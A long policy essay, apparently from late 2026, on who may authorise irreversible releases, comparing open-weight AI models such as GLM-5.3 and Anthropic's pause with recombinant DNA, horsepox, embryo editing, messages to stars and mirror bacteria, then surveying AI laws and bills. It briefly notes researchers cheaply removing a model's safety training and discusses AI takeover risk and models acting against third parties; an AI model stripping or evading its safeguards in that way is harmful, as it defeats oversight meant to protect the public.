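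Much depends on this last step. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered that total by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or be sure that the releases would lower the total rather than raise it. Greenblatt admits that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI sooner. A reader who accepted all his figures but thought this would raise the risk of a takeover by one part in 16,000 would count the releases as doubly harmful.

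The benefit may also be available with less risk. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay saw little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models, and thought they could get most of the benefit from small ones. Greenblatt says that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He also wants developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or more, and wants companies that make DNA to screen orders much more carefully.

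Greenblatt's support for openness also has a limit. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. METR's measure differs from Greenblatt's, but the best closed models may be close to his limit, and open models are usually only months behind.

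Even below that limit, Greenblatt thinks a release might be good on balance and still not be the company's decision to make. He calls releasing a model that might have these abilities "a unilateral and aggressive action", unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

The American blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on open models in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). They appeal to him because they are the only models users can truly own, which might decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". He expects criminals to misuse them, but also expects governments to overreact once something goes badly wrong. He would therefore spend political effort in advance only on dangers that might give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He says hacking will cause small disasters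 before large ones, and bioterrorism probably will too, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

Alexander accepts that his plan could fail, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no attack between a slightly dangerous model and an extremely dangerous one. He does not discuss the fact that a ban after the first disaster would stop later releases but would not remove the models already on people's disks. If the model behind the first small attack had been public for six months, a more dangerous model might be public too. His plan is reasonable if each model's dangers become apparent before anyone publishes a much more dangerous successor.

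### Is withholding just as unilateral?

If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, nobody outside the company would have voted on that decision either. A small hospital that could have used the model to find its own security flaws would have had the same complaint about being left out. The company would have owed the hospital a justification, and "we decided to be careful" would have been a weak one. But releasing a model and withholding it differ in whether anyone can undo the choice, who can correct a mistake and who gains power.

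Open-source programmers also withhold information. When someone privately reports a flaw in Drupal, Buytaert explains, its security team keeps the report secret while it prepares a fix, and then tells everyone to upgrade. The people who run Drupal websites don't vote on each delay, but few of them would want the flaw published before the fix is ready. This works because the delay is short and clearly ends when the fix is released.

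A laboratory can likewise release a model after withholding it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Releasing it immediately is worth 60 − 40 = 20 units on average. If six months of testing would reveal whether the release is good or harmful, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 units on average. Waiting is better because the laboratory can still cancel a harmful release.

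That assumes the laboratory will publish once it knows the model is safe. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that it uses the delay to become so dominant that it never publishes, and that its power then does L units of harm. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 54 − 0.3L, which is less than 20 if L is more than about 59. So someone can defend immediate release even if they think entrenched power is unlikely, provided they think it would do enough harm. Six months seems too short for one company to gain such power, but years of withholding one model after another might be long enough.

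Later generations might be able to take the power back, as governments have broken up monopolies before. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining by about 1880, and the Supreme Court had it broken up in 1911. A generation of competitors suffered in the meantime, but the country eventually corrected the mistake. A court has no comparable way to recover published weights. But Howard fears that AI could make a company too powerful for any court to control. If he is right, withholding could constrain later generations much more than releasing a hacking model does. Nobody has good evidence on how likely this is.

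More people can correct a mistaken decision to withhold than a mistaken release. The company can change its mind, a government can order it to give others access, and a rival can publish something similar. A veto, like a unilateral release, lets one actor decide for everyone, but a laboratory that keeps its own model private has no veto over anyone else's. The argument from power is therefore stronger against a law that makes every laboratory withhold, or an agreement among them to do so, than against one cautious company.

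Outsiders find it harder to notice when a company has wrongly withheld a model than when it has wrongly released one. Anyone with enough hardware can test a released model such as GLM-5.3, while most of what the public knows about a private model comes from its developer. Independent evaluators can help if the company gives them access to the model and lets them publish what they find.

Comparing who gains power supports the case for release, at least at first. A company that publishes its weights gives up control over who uses them, whereas a company that withholds them can use the model itself, choose its customers and change the terms. Republican political theorists call this kind of continuing control domination. But a release does not spread power evenly. Companies with data centres gain more than most households because a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, and criminals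 gain as well as dissidents.

### Anthropic's pause

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, describes a recent example of withholding. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, because its automated filters for spotting misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one such model while testing it further. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers".

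Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the initial training of Anthropic's next model. He wanted time to secure its weights better and improve its alignment, roughly how reliably it behaves as its makers and users intend. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January.

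Anthropic could later have withdrawn even the releases it put off. The people with most reason to complain were customers waiting for a better model, including some who would have used it for defence, but they still had the existing models. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company withdrew nothing and had released two new models as recently as 9 November. It had also ended an earlier period of restraint. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

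One objection is that Anthropic's pause was also a single company's decision. Anthropic set the standard for its filters, judged that they fell short and will judge when they are ready. Amodei acknowledges this, calling the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". He proposes legislation, including a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. If he is right that such decisions need public rules, the objection to Anthropic's pause is sound, and it also applies to Z.ai's release.

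It is also uncertain how much power Anthropic gave up. Rojas reports that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some, "but far from all", of the training delay. A company could increase its lead by withholding a model from everyone else while using it to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait before using a much stronger model in this way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts the proposed wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself will try 14.

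Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pause. One day's trading does not prove that investors liked the pause, let alone that Anthropic paused to please them. But the pause did not obviously cost shareholders money, and an outsider cannot easily tell a sacrifice from good marketing. Many of the people most worried about AI were unconvinced before the announcement. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

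Anthropic gave outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access". They can check some of its claims about models that the public cannot use, but they cannot end or extend the pause. In practice, the pause will matter only until a rival publishes the weights of a model as capable as those Anthropic is holding back.

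## Permission for irreversible acts in biology and astronomy

Anthropic decided on its pause by itself, whereas in 1974 biologists sought one that everyone in their field would observe. Since then scientists have argued about who may permit several other acts that one team could carry out but nobody could fully reverse.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories use and that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

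Others did not. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Several scientists asked the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to act, and he turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. They could not enforce this request, and many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

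The letter covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or harder to kill with drugs. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found one precedent for such self-policing. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That appeal failed at first because a team in Paris published anyway.

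In February 1975 about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and some journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that funded most of the work, issued those rules in July 1976. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

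The dangers turned out to be minimal. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. Berg thought the early caution had helped the technology succeed, because clear rules let researchers move ahead safely and calmed the public.

The scientists at Asilomar largely gave themselves permission, and a government funder turned their recommendations into rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Ben Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him and argues that Asilomar is a poor model for later technologies. Americans dominated the meeting, nobody came from the developing world, and the agenda excluded ethics and the deliberate misuse of biology.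 The scientists confined the discussion to the risks they knew best, so everyone else could do little but defer to them.

### Horsepox and the third journal

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a related virus that is not known to cause serious illness in people. An American drug company, Tonix, supported the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. The project reportedly cost about $100,000. Critics feared that publishing the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

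Evans was open about his work. His university consulted Canadian regulators, and in November 2016 he described the work to a World Health Organization (WHO) committee on smallpox research. But the virus already existed by then, and the committee's authority over smallpox experiments did not extend to horsepox. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's own committee on research that could be misused approved it.

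Evans argued that experts had long known this was possible and that governments needed to accept it and prepare. His critics answered that a published demonstration helps an attacker more than a general belief that it is possible, and that safe smallpox vaccines already existed.

His team could have destroyed the virus, so the irreversible step was publication. Two journals rejected the paper and a third accepted it, the same pattern as in the unilateralist's curse, but with editors instead of laboratories. Though the third journal may have judged the paper correctly, its committee had no mandate from the people who would suffer in a smallpox outbreak, and it decided after the work was finished, when the researchers had strong reasons to want it published. Armstrong noticed something similar among scientists who were making flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged them, they relied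 on internal reviews and on reviewers who shared their priorities, a system designed for ordinary research and not for a small chance of an enormous disaster.

### "Broad societal consensus" and the first edited children

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Doctors mostly use it on cells that a patient does not pass on, such as blood cells. But an edit to an embryo can also reach the child's future eggs or sperm, and through them the child's descendants.

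In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), set two conditions for starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Researchers would have to resolve the safety questions, and there would have to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The organisers recognised an obligation to consider "the future generations who will carry the genetic alterations". They also warned that such alterations would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country.

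They did not explain how anyone would recognise a consensus. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Impact Ethics' *Human germline genome editing* (2017) accused the academies of deciding to act alone.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The couples taking part had signed a form that described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none stopped him. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court found that he and his collaborators had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

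A second summit was opening in Hong Kong as the news broke. Its organisers called the procedure irresponsible and said it broke international norms. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) no longer mentions societal consensus. It calls for "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, largely leaving out the question of whether to proceed at all.

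Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who helped to organise the first summit but not the second, asks in *Human Genome Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, which consensus He Jiankui had broken. Scientists disagreed among themselves, but governments came closer to agreement. In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned heritable editing by law and four by official guidelines, the United States blocked it through a spending law, and the position in the other nine was unclear.

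Alta Charo, an organiser of the second summit, objected that a global consensus "is simply impossible" and asked whether anyone would calculate it by polling or voting. Baylis answers that she means neither unanimity nor majority rule. She cares most about a process in which people outside science share in the decision, and she suspects that some scientists dislike the standard for that reason.

Her suspicion may be right, but her answer gives no way to tell when the process has finished, and polls cannot settle that. In 2020 the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and found majorities in all of them in favour of using gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Yet majorities in 16 of them regarded scientific research on gene editing as a misuse of technology. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that a biotech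 founder and an investor in embryo editing have both cited the favourable result, but an opponent could cite the other one. The recent demand for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence has the same weakness.

The 2015 standard was still useful as a default. Nobody could show that a consensus existed, so everyone who accepted the standard had to wait. In practice it worked as a ban, though its supporters did not have to call it one. It lost much of its force once the academies stopped repeating it.

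Britain used a more definite test, a vote in Parliament, for a related technique that replaces the faulty mitochondrial DNA children would otherwise inherit from their mothers. Parliament voted to allow it in 2015, a regulator approved its use the following year, and doctors reported the first eight births in 2025. But Parliament represented only living Britons, and it had no power over a New York clinic that modified an embryo with a similar technique in the United States and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. That child was born in April 2016, eight months before the British regulator approved the technique.

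### Embryo editing as a business

In 2025, three American start-ups were reportedly interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded one of them, Preventive, had estimated that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Since about 2015, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of such editing. But a reporter told the radio station KQED that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

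The other two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Her view is the headline of Kleeman (2026), *'There is no way to stop this'*. But there has been no publicly confirmed birth from an edited embryo since He's third, so people have stopped it for several years.

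Three professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium on embryo editing in May 2025. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the call in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need as well as the risks. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples whose embryos would all inherit one of 19 single-gene disorders. A large embryo-editing business would therefore probably have to sell something other than disease prevention, such as greater height or intelligence.

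Parents have a better claim to decide for their own child than a laboratory has to decide for strangers. Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, replies in Undark that the choice also affects the child's descendants and puts pressure on other parents to do the same. The pressure on other parents may be the larger effect. Suppose a woman carries one copy of an edited gene that doesn't affect how many children people have. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting it. If every carrier has two children, there will be one carrier per generation on average, and the gene may well disappear by chance. A single edited birth therefore has little effect on the human gene pool, but it could change a great deal if thousands of clinics offered editing.

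### A message to Luyten's Star

Astronomers have beamed a few deliberate messages into space, starting with one from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, protested that whoever received it might be hostile. In February 2015, when some researchers wanted to send messages more systematically, critics published a statement asking for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion first. The signatories included astronomers who listen for alien signals, the science-fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk.

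No such discussion took place on the scale they wanted. In October 2017 METI International, a small American organisation led by Douglas Vakoch, worked with a Spanish music festival to send a message towards Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. The two groups used a radar station near Tromsø in Norway and needed permission only from its operators. A protocol agreed by researchers who search for alien signals asks anyone who detects one to consult internationally before replying, but it is voluntary and was written for replies rather than unprompted messages.

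Vakoch argues that a civilisation able to reach us could already have noticed our television and radar signals. His critics answer that a powerful beam aimed at one star is far easier to detect there than stray broadcasts. The chance that anybody is listening is probably tiny, and nobody can estimate it well. Any reply would arrive in about 2042 at the earliest, so the senders left almost all the consequences to later people. The critics objected that a few people with access to a transmitter should not decide for the whole planet, though they did not claim to know that the message was dangerous.

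### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of the most important ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to fight such an organism, and that the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might not attack it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild species.

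Some of the scientists who gave the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025). So far nearly everyone has agreed not to proceed. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium on making mirror cells, and ECOticias reports that two American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror organisms.

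In November 2026 mirror life was still hypothetical, though *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes research on how to detect it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus) reports that no group is known to be trying to build it and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. But in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and let more people attempt it. There is still no binding international ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for governments to act.

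The remaining dispute is about where to stop. Some researchers want to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could help them manufacture useful drugs. Others think this would bring researchers too close to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works with mirror proteins, advises against setting the limit just short of disaster, since anyone who crossed it even slightly would put everyone at risk. The chemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. If he is right, the moratorium will have prevented little useful work, because mirror bacteria would have few uses that mirror molecules do not.

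### Where restraint held

| Case | Who could act | Cost of acting | Did restraint hold? | Who spoke for later generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, mostly with money from one agency | Low for a working laboratory | Yes, until rules replaced it | Nobody in particular |
| Horsepox | A few specialist teams | About $100,000 | No | Nobody in particular |
| Edited children | Fertility clinics with gene-editing skills | Perhaps a few thousand dollars an embryo | Mostly, with three known births | The 2015 organisers, who named a duty to them |
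| Messages to the stars | Operators of a few powerful transmitters | Some hours of transmitter time | No | The critics, without any mandate |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | At least a decade of expensive work | So far | The scientists who gave the warning, also without a mandate |

Penalties seem to fit the pattern better than cost alone or the number of people able to act. A doctor who edits embryos risks prison or the loss of a licence in many countries, and a biologist who ignored the NIH rules risked losing a grant. Evans and Vakoch faced no comparable penalty. Editing an embryo is cheap, yet almost nobody has started a pregnancy with an edited one, while the horsepox project cost more and went ahead. Many laboratories observed the pause of 1974, yet a message was sent to Luyten's Star even though only a few organisations could have sent one.

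Five famous cases are too few to prove much, and two of the apparent successes are weak evidence. Nobody has had the chance to make a mirror bacterium, so restraint there is untested. The 1974 pause on all the listed experiments lasted about seven months, and the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so a laboratory that secretly broke the pause would probably have done no harm. Biologists showed that they could wait for each other briefly when they had little to lose by waiting and most of them depended on the same source of money.

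### What carries over to AI

In 2017, a group of AI researchers followed the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, meeting at the same centre and agreeing on 23 principles for their field. But the biologists of 1975 had an easier problem, because their rules covered how to keep an organism inside a laboratory. Jasanoff and her co-authors point out that the biologists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. The later sale of genetically modified crops led to decades of lawsuits, boycotts and trade disputes. An AI laboratory can copy the 1975 rules while it tests a model on its own servers, but the rules don't cover who may authorise publishing the weights.

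AI also has no equivalent of the NIH of the 1970s, an agency that paid for most of the research in its field and so could stop most of it by withholding money. Z.ai paid for GLM-5.3 itself and had customers waiting. If it had held the model back, its rivals might have taken those customers within months, whereas a biologist who waited for the Asilomar meeting mostly lost time that everyone else was losing too. To keep a voluntary pause, AI companies would have to resist much stronger temptation than the participants in any of these five cases did.

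The mirror-life scientists also had less to give up than developers of hacking models would. As Oehm notes, biologists can give up mirror bacteria, which are dangerous and not very useful, and keep mirror molecules, which are useful and not very dangerous. In a hacking model, the useful skill is also the dangerous one. A model that gave real help with biological weapons would be more like a mirror bacterium, because few customers need that ability and developers may be able to leave much of it out. An agreement not to publish such models therefore seems much more realistic than an agreement not to publish capable hacking models.

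Oehm's advice about lines applies to both kinds of model. The published outside assessments of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release, much as Evans told the WHO about horsepox after he had made it. Reviewers who are involved earlier also need the power to block a release, or at least delay it. Punishment afterwards is less useful. He Jiankui's prison sentence could not undo the births, though it probably discouraged imitators in China. A fine for publishing weights might likewise deter the next company, if the court could enforce a fine against it.

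The consensus standard would be hard to apply to AI, because people would disagree about whether it had been met and companies would lose money every month they waited. A vote by a named body at least produces an answer, though it would have the same limits as the British Parliament's vote on mitochondrial DNA.

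## What could authorise an AI release now

As of December 2026, a company needs no licence under California or EU law to publish a model's weights, and it will need none under the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January. Nearly all the duties in these laws concern disclosure. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would let a regulator refuse a release, and China has drafted export rules that might let its government do the same.

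### Duties to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and assess those risks in a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law applies to open-weight releases too, since its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy and modify it.

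But California cannot use SB 53 to refuse a release. A company could lawfully publish a capable hacking model if its framework allowed it, provided the company described its policy truthfully and followed it. The company could also wait until the day of release to publish its report, which would be too late for anyone who wanted to stop the release.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An audit may reveal that a company broke its own rules, but by then the weights could have been public for months.

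The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its technical documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also assess and reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to restrict a model might work before its weights are published, but it would be too late to recall them afterwards.

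A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. They decide for themselves what counts as acceptable, though the Commission can question their standard.

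The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight in use for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time. A model that used 40 billion weights at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^24 operations. That is below both the EU threshold and the one in California's SB 53, even if the model were very good at hacking. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but SB 53 gives California no similar power.

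The revenue threshold could also miss dangerous releases. Z.ai reported revenue of roughly $44 million for 2024, so its revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 for California's heaviest duties to apply to it as the developer of GLM-5.3.

### Bills that would require permission

Schiff (2026) argued in September for placing independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wanted a law because companies can decline to join voluntary schemes. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards.

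*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three current bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations would test the models.

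The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The third bill, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

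A licence and a veto differ most when officials are slow, because a model that needs a licence stays private until somebody approves it, while a company subject only to a veto can publish unless somebody stops it in time. If an official misses the deadline for blocking open weights, nobody can correct the mistake. This is a good reason to prefer a licence for the few models that could do grave and lasting harm. The licence should come with the quick decisions and court review that Vagle wants for any licensing system.

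The SAFE AI Act's timetable is also a problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Open models usually trail closed ones by less than a year, so a dangerous ability that closed models gained on the day the bill passed would probably reach open-weight models long before testing became compulsory.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This might help a hospital if a model attacked it without being instructed to, but would not obviously help if a criminal used GLM-5.3 for the attack.

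Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could restrict open weights more severely. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers lose that ability once they publish a model's weights, so unless Congress added an exception, the bill would in effect ban open release of every model it covered.

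Companies are trying to influence the rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Companies have useful knowledge to offer legislators, but a regulator's approval would mean less to a hospital if the companies had written the test.

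### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they or others could effectively reduce the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, would put it on the government.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe a more detailed scheme of this kind. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and open weights. Models for research could be open or gated, depending on their capability. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, through systems that record use and can cut off access. Independent evaluators would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and assign it to the strictest tier that any of these indicated. A model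 that was weak in general but could run for days without supervision might therefore be placed in the most restricted tier.

Evaluators would also test whether further training could remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Evaluators would have learned little about the altered copy from any test of the original model.

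One weakness is that Toh and Jain define the top tier partly as models "at or near the frontier", a standard that rises as models improve. A hacking model might drop into a lower tier after a year because better models had appeared, even though it could still do everything it did before. That would be reasonable only if hospitals had repaired their software in the meantime. For open weights, the tier should depend on what the model can do against the defences people actually have.

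| Law or proposal | Who decides on a release | Main evidence | Whom the decider answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer | Its own tests, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Its owners, with fines from the state |
| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | The developer's risk assessment | Its owners and the Commission |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Tests by independent organisations | The US government |
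| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Tests by government evaluators | Its owners and the US government |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | National evaluation bodies | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | National governments |

None of these schemes appoints anyone to speak for later generations. The EU code comes closest to mentioning their position, since it treats difficulty of reversal as one sign of a systemic risk. Later people would still benefit from a refusal to authorise a release, at least for a while.

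### When another country says yes

A national licence binds only companies that the government can reach, so it can leave the decision to the most permissive state.

On 12 June 2026, the US government required a licence for any foreigner's access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, a Chinese laboratory released open weights the next day, and Washington later reversed its decision.

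Khawam argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". For open weights, the controls must apply before publication, such as when a company buys chips or while the weights are still on its own servers. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that an earlier American rule restricted transfers of the most advanced models' weights but did not apply to open-source models. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing its weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later.

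Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the government bans. If it banned publication, developers abroad could still publish. If it banned hosting, the main download sites would have to remove the files, but people could still share copies. If it banned American companies from using Chinese open models, as officials reportedly considered in July, criminals would keep using them after law-abiding businesses had stopped.

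Critics also warn that the United States would lose its influence if it restricted open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security expects that shutting down American work on them would drive users worldwide to Chinese models. These objections are serious against a broad ban but weaker against testing the few most dangerous models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but insists that open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

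China may not remain the more permissive state. In a July speech, its leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also called for "security and controllability". Nine days earlier, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about seven weeks after the Reuters report, so the Chinese government at least had the chance to object.

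On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through websites, apps or a developer's servers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and anything already public would be exempt. One stated aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, adds that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

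CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Public consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules resemble the draft, some Chinese companies may need a licence to publish weights before Congress requires one of any American company.

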